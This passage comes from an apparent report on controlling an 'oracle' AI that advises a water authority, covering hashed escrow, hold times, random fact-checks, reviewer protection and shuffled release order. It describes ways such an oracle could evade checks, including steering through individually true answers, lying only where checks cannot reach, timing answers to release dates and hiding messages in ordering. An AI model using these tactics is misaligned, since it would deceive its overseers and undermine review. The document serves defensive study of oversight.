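The ledger is weaker evidence about timing. Anthropic states that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To know when a hash appeared, an outsider needs a copy from a source Anthropic doesn't control. The authority could provide one cheaply by printing its 12 hashes in a newspaper.

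A hash also can't show that the sealed text is what the oracle wrote, because someone could have changed it before hashing. A capable AI might also one day undermine the mathematics that any such scheme depends on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. This is a remote risk for a water board, because HAWK is not a hash function and the oracle would need a human accomplice to swap the files.

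### Waiting before reading and waiting before acting

The authority can impose two kinds of delay. A hold before reading keeps the answers in escrow while reviewers look for signs of steering. It can't weaken the advisers' first impressions, because they haven't formed any yet. A hold before acting starts once the advisers have read the answers and bars the board from making related decisions until a fixed date.

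The second delay would have prevented the board from cutting the maintenance budget after reading that the old works had six years left. For this to work, the ban has to cover budgets, tenders and staffing as well as the choice of plant. The delay may also give the advisers time to get over a persuasive answer, but that depends on how quickly persuasion fades.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best measurement of how much of an AI's persuasive effect remains after about a month. British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to an AI instructed to persuade them. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

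Some effects barely fade over two weeks, which is closer to the delay a board might tolerate. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes chatbots that argued either for following moral duties or for judging acts by their consequences. Both kinds still affected people's moral views two weeks later. The shift towards duty had partly worn off, but the shift towards consequences showed no significant decline. That last result seems to be based on only about 64 people, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

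*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which a conversation with an AI made people more willing to recognise the limits of their knowledge. After 14 days the effect was 102% of its original size, though the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly half. A general attitude may also last longer than a specific opinion, such as one about water filters.

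The oracle's sealed answers are fixed text, which tends to persuade less than conversation does. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel for how long such effects last. Its three studies, which surveyed people repeatedly after showing them partisan media, suggest that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. The paper also considers whether the effects of several exposures add up, as those of the 12 slightly slanted answers would in the earlier example, but concludes that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

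The fading seen in these studies is not a strong reason to wait. Participants gave their opinions again after a gap, but the board will probably have the oracle's answers in front of it when it votes, and rereading them could restore any effect that had faded. A delay also gives board members time to forget accurate facts.

Cooling-off periods in consumer law rest on a similar hope. Many countries let a customer cancel a doorstep sale within a few days, when the salesman is no longer in the room. These laws are a precedent for the rule but provide little evidence of its effect here, because the customer has already signed and must take the trouble to cancel, while the board has not yet committed itself to anything. For the authority, the better reason for a hold before acting is that it stops the board from making decisions between answers, even if nobody's opinion fades.

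### How long to hold a batch

A longer hold gives reviewers more time to find steering, but the authority pays for the delay. A simple model balances the two. Let p be the chance that the batch steers its readers, H the harm if it succeeds, r the weekly rate at which reviewers find steering that is there, and c the weekly cost of waiting. If reviewers are equally likely to find it in any week, the chance that they have missed it after t weeks is e^(−rt). The total expected cost is

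C(t) = pH·e^(−rt) + ct

An extra week of waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs. The best hold is where the two balance, which is where the derivative of C is zero:

−rpH·e^(−rt) + c = 0

t* = ln(rpH/c) / r

Suppose p is 1%, H is £10 million, r is 0.5 and c is £20,000. Then rpH is £50,000 a week, and the best hold is ln(2.5)/0.5, or about 1.8 weeks. This hold lowers the expected cost from £100,000 to about £77,000, of which £40,000 is remaining expected harm and nearly £37,000 is the cost of waiting.

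If rpH is no greater than c, no hold is worthwhile. The loss from even the first day of waiting is at least as large as the harm it prevents, and later days prevent less harm because the reviewers have less left to find. In the example, this happens when p is 0.4% or less.

Both p and r are guesses. Nobody has measured how often an oracle steers its readers, or how quickly reviewers would notice. The answer is sensitive to both, as these best holds show (H and c are unchanged):

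| Chance that the batch steers (p) | r = 0.1 a week | r = 0.5 a week | r = 2 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no hold | no hold | no hold |
| 1% | no hold | 1.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 10% | 16.1 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

Better reviewers sometimes justify a longer hold. The recommended hold is short when reviewers are very slow, because waiting for them wastes money, and also when they are very fast, because they finish early. Whatever the value of r, the longest hold the formula can recommend is pH/(2.718c), which is about 1.84 weeks when p is 1%. An authority that has no idea how good its reviewers are can therefore still rule out a six-month hold, provided it trusts its guesses about p, H and c.

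The rate r also depends on how much the reviewers have to read. Anthropic's project is an extreme case, in which its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2026 and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. Twelve answers are manageable, but an authority that wrote 1,023 questions to cover ten rounds of follow-ups would have about 85 times as much to check.

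The model also assumes that reviewers would eventually find any steering. If half of all steering were too subtle for them ever to find, the best hold would fall to about three days and save only about £1,000 of the original £100,000. If they could never find 60% of it, no hold would save money. The quality of the review, the subject of the next section, therefore matters more than an extra week of holding.

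The same formula shows roughly how fast an effect fades during a hold before acting. If 36% to 42% of an effect survives a month, it fades at a rate of about 0.20 to 0.24 a week. If harm is proportional to the remaining effect and waiting costs £20,000 a week, the rate must be above 0.2 for the authority to gain by waiting. Fading alone therefore barely justifies the wait, even if nobody rereads the answers.

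### How escrow fails

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access and the length of the hold. If six people can open the answers and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in any week, the chance of a leak is 11% over two weeks and 45% over ten. A membrane supplier that learned it was the only one with room for another order could raise its price before the board met. Publishing hashes also makes a leak more damaging, since anyone who obtains an answer and its random number can prove that the answer is genuine. The custodian should store the random numbers separately, so that someone who obtains only an answer can't do this.

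Custodians may also read the answers without leaking them. A hash would not reveal this, because reading a file doesn't change it. Dividing the key helps only after the machine has sealed the answers, so whoever administers that machine could copy them beforehand. A custodian who has read that the old works will fail in six years might mention to an adviser that time is short. The adviser would then have one answer early and without review. This is the main reason to choose custodians who don't normally talk to the advisers.

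Other answers go out of date. The demand forecast for 2045 will hardly change in a month, but the list of suppliers with free capacity might. The oracle can't revise the list because its session is over. Each answer should therefore have an expiry date, after which a member of staff checks the facts against ordinary sources, in this case by phoning the suppliers.

Warnings lose the most value when they are delayed. Holtman points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope to act in time to prove its predictions false. If the oracle answers question 1 by predicting that a filter will probably fail next week, holding that answer for two weeks makes the prediction more likely to come true. This is why the protocol has an urgent route.

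Coordinated disclosure faces the same tension, since users stay exposed while the details remain secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model in April as strikingly capable at computer security. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The wait protects users only if somebody uses it to fix the software, just as a hold protects readers only if somebody reviews the answers.

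Finally, the oracle may foresee the release date and tailor its answer to it. For example, if it expects release on 25 March, it could alarm readers by writing "The supplier's order book closes on 31 March", which would be useless to someone reading it on 10 April. An oracle that cares only about its reward has no reason to do this if its episode ends before release. One with other goals might, and it could often work out the date from the board's published calendar or from dates in the questions. Holtman also warns that an oracle with wide freedom in phrasing may choose words that make its prediction come true.

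The authority can make this harder by choosing the release date at random and keeping it secret from the oracle. If every release time in a four-week period were equally likely, the expected cost in the earlier example would be about £83,000 instead of £77,000. The extra £6,000 protects against answers that depend on a particular date, but not against an answer like "prices will be higher next month", which creates the same pressure whenever the advisers read it.

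## Reviewing held answers before anyone acts

During the hold, the reviewers check a random selection of the 12 answers for truth, then read the whole batch to see whether it favours one design. Checking for truth is more straightforward, and the reviewers can use simple statistics to work out how much it achieves. But all four answers in the contract plan may be true, so only reading the whole batch has a chance of exposing the plan.

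### Checking a random selection

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly checking about a thousand of its answers. Checking that many gives a good estimate of how far to trust the oracle, no matter how many questions it has answered.

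Suppose a share p of the oracle's answers is false. The chance that n randomly chosen answers are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewers check 1,000 answers and find no errors, the 95% limit on p comes from solving

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.003. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the answers are false.

Checking a random sample of the held answers is reassuring about careless mistakes but much less so about a rare, deliberate lie. If an oracle gives 10,000 answers and lies in one, a random check of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the lie.

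The water authority has only 12 answers. Suppose it checks 4 of them. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of checking at least one of the 4 answers in the contract plan is

1 − C(8, 4)/C(12, 4) = 1 − 70/495 ≈ 86%

If only one answer in the batch is false, the authority has only a 1 in 3 chance of checking it. If all four checked answers are true, the authority can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than five of the 12 are false. It could combine results from many batches, but at four checks per batch it would need 250 batches to reach a thousand checks.

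### Why the draw comes after the answers

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* insists that the questions to check be chosen at random, after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can work out that the authority will check question 8, on past failures, it can answer that question carefully and lie in its other answers. Choosing in advance and keeping the choice secret is riskier, because a staff member who knows which answers will be checked may word those questions more carefully. The authority could publish its 12 hashes on Friday and use Saturday's national lottery numbers to pick the four questions.

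Drawing the sample late doesn't help if the oracle can tell which questions are checkable. It can work out, for example, that nobody can check the demand forecast for 2045 this month. If it gives false answers only to questions that can't be checked, the reviewers will find nothing even after a thousand checks, and their 0.3% limit will apply only to the checkable questions. The paper therefore recommends asking only questions that people could answer themselves. The authority can't fully follow this advice because it needs some forecasts, but reviewers can at least check the population figures and the method behind those forecasts.

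Test questions with known answers have the same weakness. A question about a treatment plant that opened in 1998 would look out of place among 12 questions about a decision due this year.

The paper also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie then goes undetected only if they all happen to tell the same one. This would let the authority compare all 12 answers instead of 4, but the oracles may also make the same honest mistake.

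### When an answer fails

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn in *Thinking inside the box* that if reviewers discard false answers and use the rest, the oracle can choose what its readers never see. Suppose the oracle wants to keep the advisers from learning that a refurbishment would add ten years to the life of the old works. It can answer question 12 by claiming that a refurbishment would add 400 years. The reviewers discard this absurd answer, and the advisers receive 11 true ones that don't mention refurbishment.

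Asking the question again after a rejection creates a different problem. If the reviewers miss a misleading answer 20% of the time, an oracle that gives five independent misleading answers has a 67% chance of getting at least one past them. This can happen without the oracle intending it, because asking until an answer passes selects for answers the reviewers can't fault. Training the oracle on the reviewers' verdicts has the same effect more slowly.

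Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom propose stopping to investigate. The water authority would keep all 12 answers sealed and find out why one was false. If the oracle repeated a misprint from a supplier's catalogue, the authority can correct the source and prepare a new batch. If nobody can explain the error, the board should rely on ordinary engineering advice, which it needs anyway in case the draw erases the batch.

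The oracle can still block the whole batch by giving one false answer, but it can no longer remove only an inconvenient fact. This is an improvement unless delay helps the oracle, for example because a late decision would force the board into an emergency contract.

### True answers that point the same way

The 86% figure is the chance that the fact-checkers will check part of the contract plan, not the chance that they'll detect it, since true answers pass. A random selection of four answers has only a 1 in 495 chance of being exactly the four in the plan, so the fact-checkers will hardly ever see them together.

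Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a general form of this mistake, which they call trajectory neglect. It includes concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found a bad reply in a sample. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, so a reviewer who labels the replies one at a time would approve them all. But over many sessions the chatbot may keep endorsing the same view until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

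This is a position paper without an experiment, and its main evidence comes from social media, where a feed can be narrow even if every post in it is acceptable. Li and colleagues don't claim that repeated use is generally harmful, and they cite a four-week randomized study of chatbot use that found no significant effects of the conditions it assigned. Much of their concern is about chatbots that adapt to a user's reactions. A sealed batch prevents that adaptation, but their point about sampling still applies.

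Reviewers can look for a common direction by counting how many answers favour each design. Nine of the authority's questions, numbers 3 to 11, compare the two designs or their suppliers. A clerk can replace "membrane" and "sand filter" with "design A" and "design B" and remove other obvious clues before reviewers judge which design each answer favours. If each answer were equally likely to favour either design, eight or more of the nine would favour the same one only about 4% of the time.

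A lopsided count doesn't prove that the oracle is slanted, because membranes may be better. The answers also aren't independent, as a plant that costs less to build will probably add less to household bills. Reviewers can learn more by asking which options each answer rules out and what would bring them back. The answer to question 1 rules out keeping the old works beyond six years, and the answer to question 12 might reverse that. A reviewer who writes this down has found the weak point of the contract plan without deciding whether anyone intended it. Li and colleagues similarly propose treating increasingly narrow recommendations as a warning sign, though nobody has yet validated it.

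### How well people and models detect manipulation

Software that flags manipulative text would save the reviewers a lot of work. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared the output of such tools with changes in people's beliefs. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and to rate a related statement from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benign hidden aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest.

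The researchers ran nine measures from earlier detection methods on every transcript. Only one, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change. The correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The tools may still recognize manipulative tactics, as they were designed to do. Shen and colleagues point out that manipulative language doesn't always change minds, and that subtle steering can do so without setting off a detector.

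They also asked four AI models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, but the typical error was still 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the best model was only slightly more accurate than guessing the average change for everyone. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its replies to the person. The researchers suggest this was because the steering was more obvious, which a capable oracle would presumably avoid.

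Accurate warnings can help people a great deal. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people discuss a topic with a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful view. For 238 participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could open a label to see the tactic and the hidden aim. People without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and those with warnings moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%.

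However, the labels came from the chatbot itself. It had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. Two members of Smith's team labelled 100 replies from the text alone and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The water authority's reviewers also have only the text, so they face the same difficulty, and the answers they must judge may come from a much subtler source.

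The trial also had no group that received warnings about an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from accurate labels and how much from general distrust, which would also make people ignore good advice. Participants in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final ratings, so an adviser's confidence is a poor sign that a warning has worked.

If reviewers often disagree, the authority has to decide how many objections should stop a release. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent reviewers each notice steering half the time and wrongly suspect 10% of clean batches. If one objection is enough, the authority catches 88% of steering but also stops 27% of clean batches. Requiring two objections lowers these figures to 50% and about 3%. If 1% of batches steer their readers, about 3% of the batches stopped by a single objection would be real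 cases, compared with 15% of those stopped by two. It would be sensible to let one objection trigger a closer look and require two to halt the release, although a false answer should halt it regardless of how many reviewers object.

### Protecting the reviewers

The reviewers read the answers before anyone else, so anything in them that could influence the advisers could influence the reviewers first. A reviewer who already believes that membranes are the only option will probably see nothing odd in an answer that assumes it.

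The fact-checkers are easy to protect from manipulation by the oracle. An engineer can answer a selected question from ordinary sources without seeing the oracle's answer, and a clerk can then compare the two. Reviewers who look for a common direction are harder to protect because they have to read several of the oracle's answers together.

Suppose a clerk randomly sorts the 12 answers into four groups of three. The table compares four ways of sharing them out. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example of slant, that each answer multiplies an undecided reader's odds of favouring membranes by 1.15.

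| Arrangement | Answers per reviewer | Total readings | Chance that one reviewer sees the whole contract plan | Reviewer's belief in membranes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 12 | 12 | 100% | 84% |
| Four reviewers read one group each | 3 | 12 | 0% | 60% |
| Six reviewers read two groups each | 6 | 36 | 18% | 70% |
| Four reviewers read three groups each | 9 | 36 | 84% | 78% |

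If the answers are split into four groups and each reviewer reads one, the reviewers stay fairly neutral but can't see the plan. If six reviewers each read a different pair of groups, then for any two answers, at least one reviewer reads both. This would be enough to catch two answers that are safe alone but dangerous together. If four reviewers each skip a different group, the total amount of reading is the same, but for any three answers, at least one reviewer reads all three. That seems the best choice against a plan with four parts, as long as the reviewers have no vote and stay away from the advisers until the board has decided.

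Rotating reviewers limits each person's exposure over time. If the same person reviewed two full batches with the same slant, the 84% would become 97%. New reviewers haven't seen the earlier batches, though, so they could miss a gradual slant across all of them. The clerk can keep a running count of which design each answer favoured, which records the pattern without anyone rereading the text. Replacing only half the reviewers each time would also keep some experience.

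The authority could also measure the effect on reviewers by asking them to rate the two designs before and after they read. Reviewers then wouldn't have to recognize tactics, but this method needs more people than most authorities have. In Smith and colleagues' trial, the 15.3-point change among people without warnings had a standard deviation of 25 points. With four reviewers, the average change would have a standard error of 12.5 points, so an effect of that size could easily arise by chance. The authority would need more than 20 reviewers for a good chance of detecting it, and would still have to work out whether good evidence had changed their minds. A related method, comparing groups of advisers who read different answers, belongs in the discussion of the draw that assigns them.

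### Answers that a machine can check

Some answers need very little trust in the oracle or the reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased AI model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. If the check succeeds, the proof is valid whatever the model was trying to achieve. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. They also have to judge its assumptions and importance, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

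The other manuscripts depend on human readers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because they aren't a random sample and most of the checking has yet to happen.

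The sign error also shows why a sample of answers can be less informative than it looks. If the water authority writes the same wrong completion date into several questions, the answers to those questions may all be wrong. Reviewers should therefore check shared assumptions separately instead of relying on the random draw to reveal errors in them.

Human review is slow. Experts typically need months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result in those papers took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even at an optimistic three working days per manuscript, one mathematician would need about ten years to review all 722.

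Checking a proof by machine also doesn't test claims about how new the work is, which can be what matters most to readers. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results. According to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the arguments. Experts who spent days reading the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

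Few of the authority's answers can be checked the way a Lean proof can. A spreadsheet can recalculate household bills from given costs, and a clerk can look up past failures in public records, but an engineer may need weeks to judge how each design would cope with a drought. The hold has to last long enough for the slowest of these checks, and the custodian should not release the other answers as they pass. If the custodian did, the advisers would read the most easily checked answers first, and an oracle could influence the order by making some answers harder to check.

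## Shuffling and spacing the order of release

When the reviewers finish, the custodian has to release the 12 answers in some order. Releasing them in the order of the questions would suit the contract plan. If staff chose the order, they might steer the advisers themselves, perhaps without meaning to. A random order avoids both problems, but its value depends on how much the order affects readers.

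### When order changes a reader's mind

The order of the answers makes no difference to an ideal reader, who revises beliefs using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each new piece of evidence. Suppose an adviser starts at even odds on membranes, one answer doubles the odds, and another divides them by three. The adviser ends at odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%, whichever answer comes first.

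This holds only if the order carries no information of its own, which a random shuffle ensures, and if the adviser waits for the last answer before acting.

Real readers depart from the ideal in different ways. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) gave people four signals about a hidden fact, one at a time, and asked for their belief after each. The order affected only a quarter to a third of them. These people overreacted when the latest signal contradicted the earlier ones, and their beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contrary signal came last than when it came earlier. If advisers resemble these participants, a group of four has a 68% to 80% chance of including at least one person affected by the order.

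The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of how this happens. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the more strongly people believe something, the more bad news lowers their belief and the less good news raises it. In a simple version, an adviser whose belief in membranes is S, between 0 and 1, revises it as follows:

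after a favourable answer of strength a: S becomes S + a(1 − S)

after an unfavourable answer of strength b: S becomes S − bS

Suppose the adviser starts at 50% and reads two answers, one that membranes are cheap to run and another that they have often failed elsewhere. Both have a strength of 0.4. If the good news comes first, the adviser's belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the bad news comes first, it falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. The order alone determines whether the adviser ends above or below 50%. The 16-point gap is the product of the two strengths, a × b, and doesn't depend on where the adviser started.

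If both answers favour membranes, the gap disappears. Each answer multiplies the adviser's remaining doubt, 1 − S, by 0.6, so two of them reduce it from 50% to 18% in either order. The model therefore predicts that the last answer has extra weight only when the evidence is mixed.

Experience and training don't seem to remove order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that participants gave extra weight to the latest evidence when evidence conflicted, even after training intended to help them. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order influenced experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were influenced instead by a client's preference, which did not affect the experienced group.

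The contract plan also uses order effects, which the model leaves out. Advisers who have crossed sand filters off the list may ignore later answers about them, so an early answer can matter more than a late one. A random order helps because the authority doesn't have to know which order effect its advisers are prone to.

### Evidence from search rankings

The best-known experiments on the order of written information use search engines. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues gave 3,600 people up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals to become Britain's prime minister in 2015. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. Some people saw pages favouring Cameron first, some saw pages favouring Miliband first, and the rest saw a list that alternated between the two.

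The number of people who said they would vote for the candidate at the top rose by 39.0%. The rise was 22.1% in a second experiment, where a banner warned people that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% in a third, where a mark beside each result also showed which candidate it favoured. Only the alternating list eliminated the effect.

These percentages are relative to the number of people who favoured the candidate at the start. If that was 50 people out of 100, a rise of 39% means the ranking has won over about 20 more. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticises an earlier study that used the same measure, because it adds together the shifts towards rival candidates when a real manipulator would favour only one. In the most realistic part of that study, Indian voters chose among three candidates they knew, shortly before a real election. Zweig calculates that biased rankings moved only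 2% to 4% of them. Water engineers who know the two designs are probably more like these voters than like people who have only just heard of the candidates.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran an independent test and published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. They showed 364 people with mild opinions ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported one side and five the other, in rankings that ranged from well mixed to completely one-sided at the top. About 70% changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change didn't differ significantly between rankings. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one.

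That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the main test measured how far people moved but not in which direction. In an unplanned analysis of the most one-sided rankings, people who saw the supporting pages first moved 0.50 points towards support, while people who saw the opposing pages first moved 0.17 points away from it.

The ranking probably mattered because it affected what people read. When supporting pages came first, they made up 74% of the pages people opened, compared with 32% when they came last. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, Draws and colleagues found no sign that the ranking mattered. That group is small, but it is the closest match to advisers who have to read all 12 answers. A shuffle will probably help such advisers less than the 39.0% figure suggests, and the authority should make sure they read every answer.

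A random shuffle also differs from an alternating list. Suppose six answers favour membranes and six favour sand filters, each with a strength of 0.15 in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, and an adviser starts at 50%.

| Order of the 12 answers | Belief in membranes afterwards |
|---|---|
| All six for sand filters, then all six for membranes | 69% |
| All six for membranes, then all six for sand filters | 31% |
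| Alternating | 47% or 53%, depending on which comes last |
| Random shuffle | 50% on average, typically within about 7 points |

Shuffling removes the bias on average, but one particular shuffle can still favour a design by luck. Alternating between answers that favour each design reduces this risk, and the reviewers' count of which design each answer favours would make it possible. But alternating needs roughly equal numbers on both sides, so it would do little if eight of the nine comparative answers favoured membranes. It also depends on the reviewers classifying each answer correctly.

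### Drawing the order

The authority draws the order after the machine has sealed the answers and the authority has published their hashes. If the oracle knew beforehand that its answer on contract terms would come last, it could write that answer for readers who had already seen the other 11. The random numbers must come from a source that the oracle can neither predict nor influence. A program on the oracle's own machine is a poor choice, because with many such programs, anyone who knows the starting value can work out the numbers.

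Pulling 12 numbered balls from a bag in front of the notary and the auditor is a good enough way to shuffle the answers. The lottery numbers that chose four answers for checking are less suitable for this. Twelve answers have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, but a lottery that picks six numbers from 59 has only about 45 million possible results, so a single lottery draw could never produce most of the orders.

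If nobody trusts anyone else with the bag, the notary, the auditor and the engineer from another district can each write down a secret number from 0 to 479,001,599 and seal it. They open all three, add them, divide the sum by 479,001,600 and keep the remainder. A list published in advance assigns an order to each possible remainder. The result is random as long as at least one of the three picked a number at random and kept it secret. All three have to open their numbers, because anyone allowed to refuse after seeing the other two could block a result they disliked.

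Whatever the method, the first draw must be final. A clerk who could secretly redraw would need only 24 attempts on average to put the four answers of the contract plan in the right order.

### What a shuffle can stop

The contract plan needs the answers to questions 1, 3, 6 and 7 to be released in that order. Four answers have 4! = 24 possible orders, and a shuffle makes them equally likely, so the chance of getting the right order is 1 in 24, about 4%, wherever the other eight answers fall. The chance is 1 in 2 for a plan that needs two answers in order and 1 in 120 for a plan that needs five.

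The figure of 1 in 24 also assumes that only one order works. If the plan requires only that the contract terms come after the other three answers, 6 of the 24 orders work and the chance is 1 in 4. An oracle that expected a shuffle would do better to use a short or flexible plan, or to slant its answers.

The authority could shuffle once for everyone or separately for each adviser. With one shuffle, there is a 4% chance that all four advisers read the plan in order. With separate shuffles, there is a 16% chance that at least one does, but almost no chance that all four do. Separate shuffles are better if the advisers talk to each other, because an adviser who read about the 25-year contract first can raise it with one who didn't.

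Shuffling delays a plan but does not prevent it if the oracle keeps answering questions indefinitely. If each answer is equally likely to be any of the plan's four steps, readers wait an average of four answers for the first step, four more for the second, and so on, so the plan takes 16 answers on average. It has a 35% chance of being complete after 12 answers and an 89% chance after 24. Without shuffling, the plan would take four answers, so shuffling only makes it four times slower on average. This calculation assumes that readers remember earlier steps and that steps arriving out of order don't damage the plan.

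A closed batch avoids this because each answer appears only once. But the authority will probably commission more batches. If the oracle tried a new four-step plan in every batch, with a 1 in 24 chance of success each time, its chance of having succeeded at least once would exceed 50% by the seventeenth batch.

If the oracle could choose the order in which it delivered 12 answers, it could also hide a message of log₂(12!) ≈ 28.8 bits in that order, enough to spell any six-letter word. The fixed list of questions should prevent this, and the shuffle destroys any such message if staff have let the oracle choose the order anyway. Shuffling the answers doesn't change the order of items within an answer, though. The order of a list of five suppliers can carry another 6.9 bits, so a clerk should alphabetize such lists.

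If each answer makes sense only after the one before it, only one order is possible and the shuffle does nothing. Even a few such links can keep a plan in order. Suppose the answer to question 3 can't be understood without the answer to question 1, nor 6 without 3, nor 7 without 6, while the other eight answers stand alone. Nearly 20 million orders remain possible, but the contract plan is in the right order in all of them.

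The rule that every question must make sense by itself prevents most of these links. The oracle could still write an answer that sends readers looking for another one, such as one saying that the supplier's terms "matter only if the works must close soon". To test for this, the clerk can give each answer to a person who has seen none of the others and ask what else that person would need to know. If many answers fail the test, the authority should not count the shuffle as a safeguard for that batch.

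### Influence that survives a random order

Two recent papers measure the effect of repeated exposure to the same bias. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,488 undecided American voters. Each experiment simulated one platform and showed people biased content three times. The table shows the total rise in votes for the favoured candidate.

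| Simulated platform | After one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa, a voice assistant | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

The influence accumulated on all three platforms, although later exposures added less. The search experiment used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom participants already knew well, which may be why its figures are much lower. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the voice assistant that is closer to an oracle's situation. One biased answer raised votes for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, and six raised them by 65.8%. The share of people who suspected bias rose from 4.9% to 40.7%, so a slanted batch may be easier to notice than a single slanted answer.

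In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) then combined the three platforms and randomized their order for each person. American participants chose between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. The search engine ranked pages in favour of one candidate, the social media feed included an alert about a scandal involving his opponent, and the voice assistant gave an answer that supported the favoured candidate. Among the 365 people who saw biased content, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 42.4% after the first platform, 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. Only about 5% of these people showed awareness of bias.

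If half of these people favoured the candidate at the start, his support rose from 50% to about 71%, then 78%, then 83%. The second and third platforms added less than the first, partly because fewer people were left to persuade. The second and third each won over about 24% of those who still preferred his rival.

This is what we would expect from Hogarth and Einhorn's model when every message points the same way. Alternating the search results worked because it gave people a balanced selection at the top of the list. Randomizing the platforms changed the order, but all three messages still favoured the same man. Shuffling the answers therefore gives the authority's reviewers no reason to search less carefully for a common direction.

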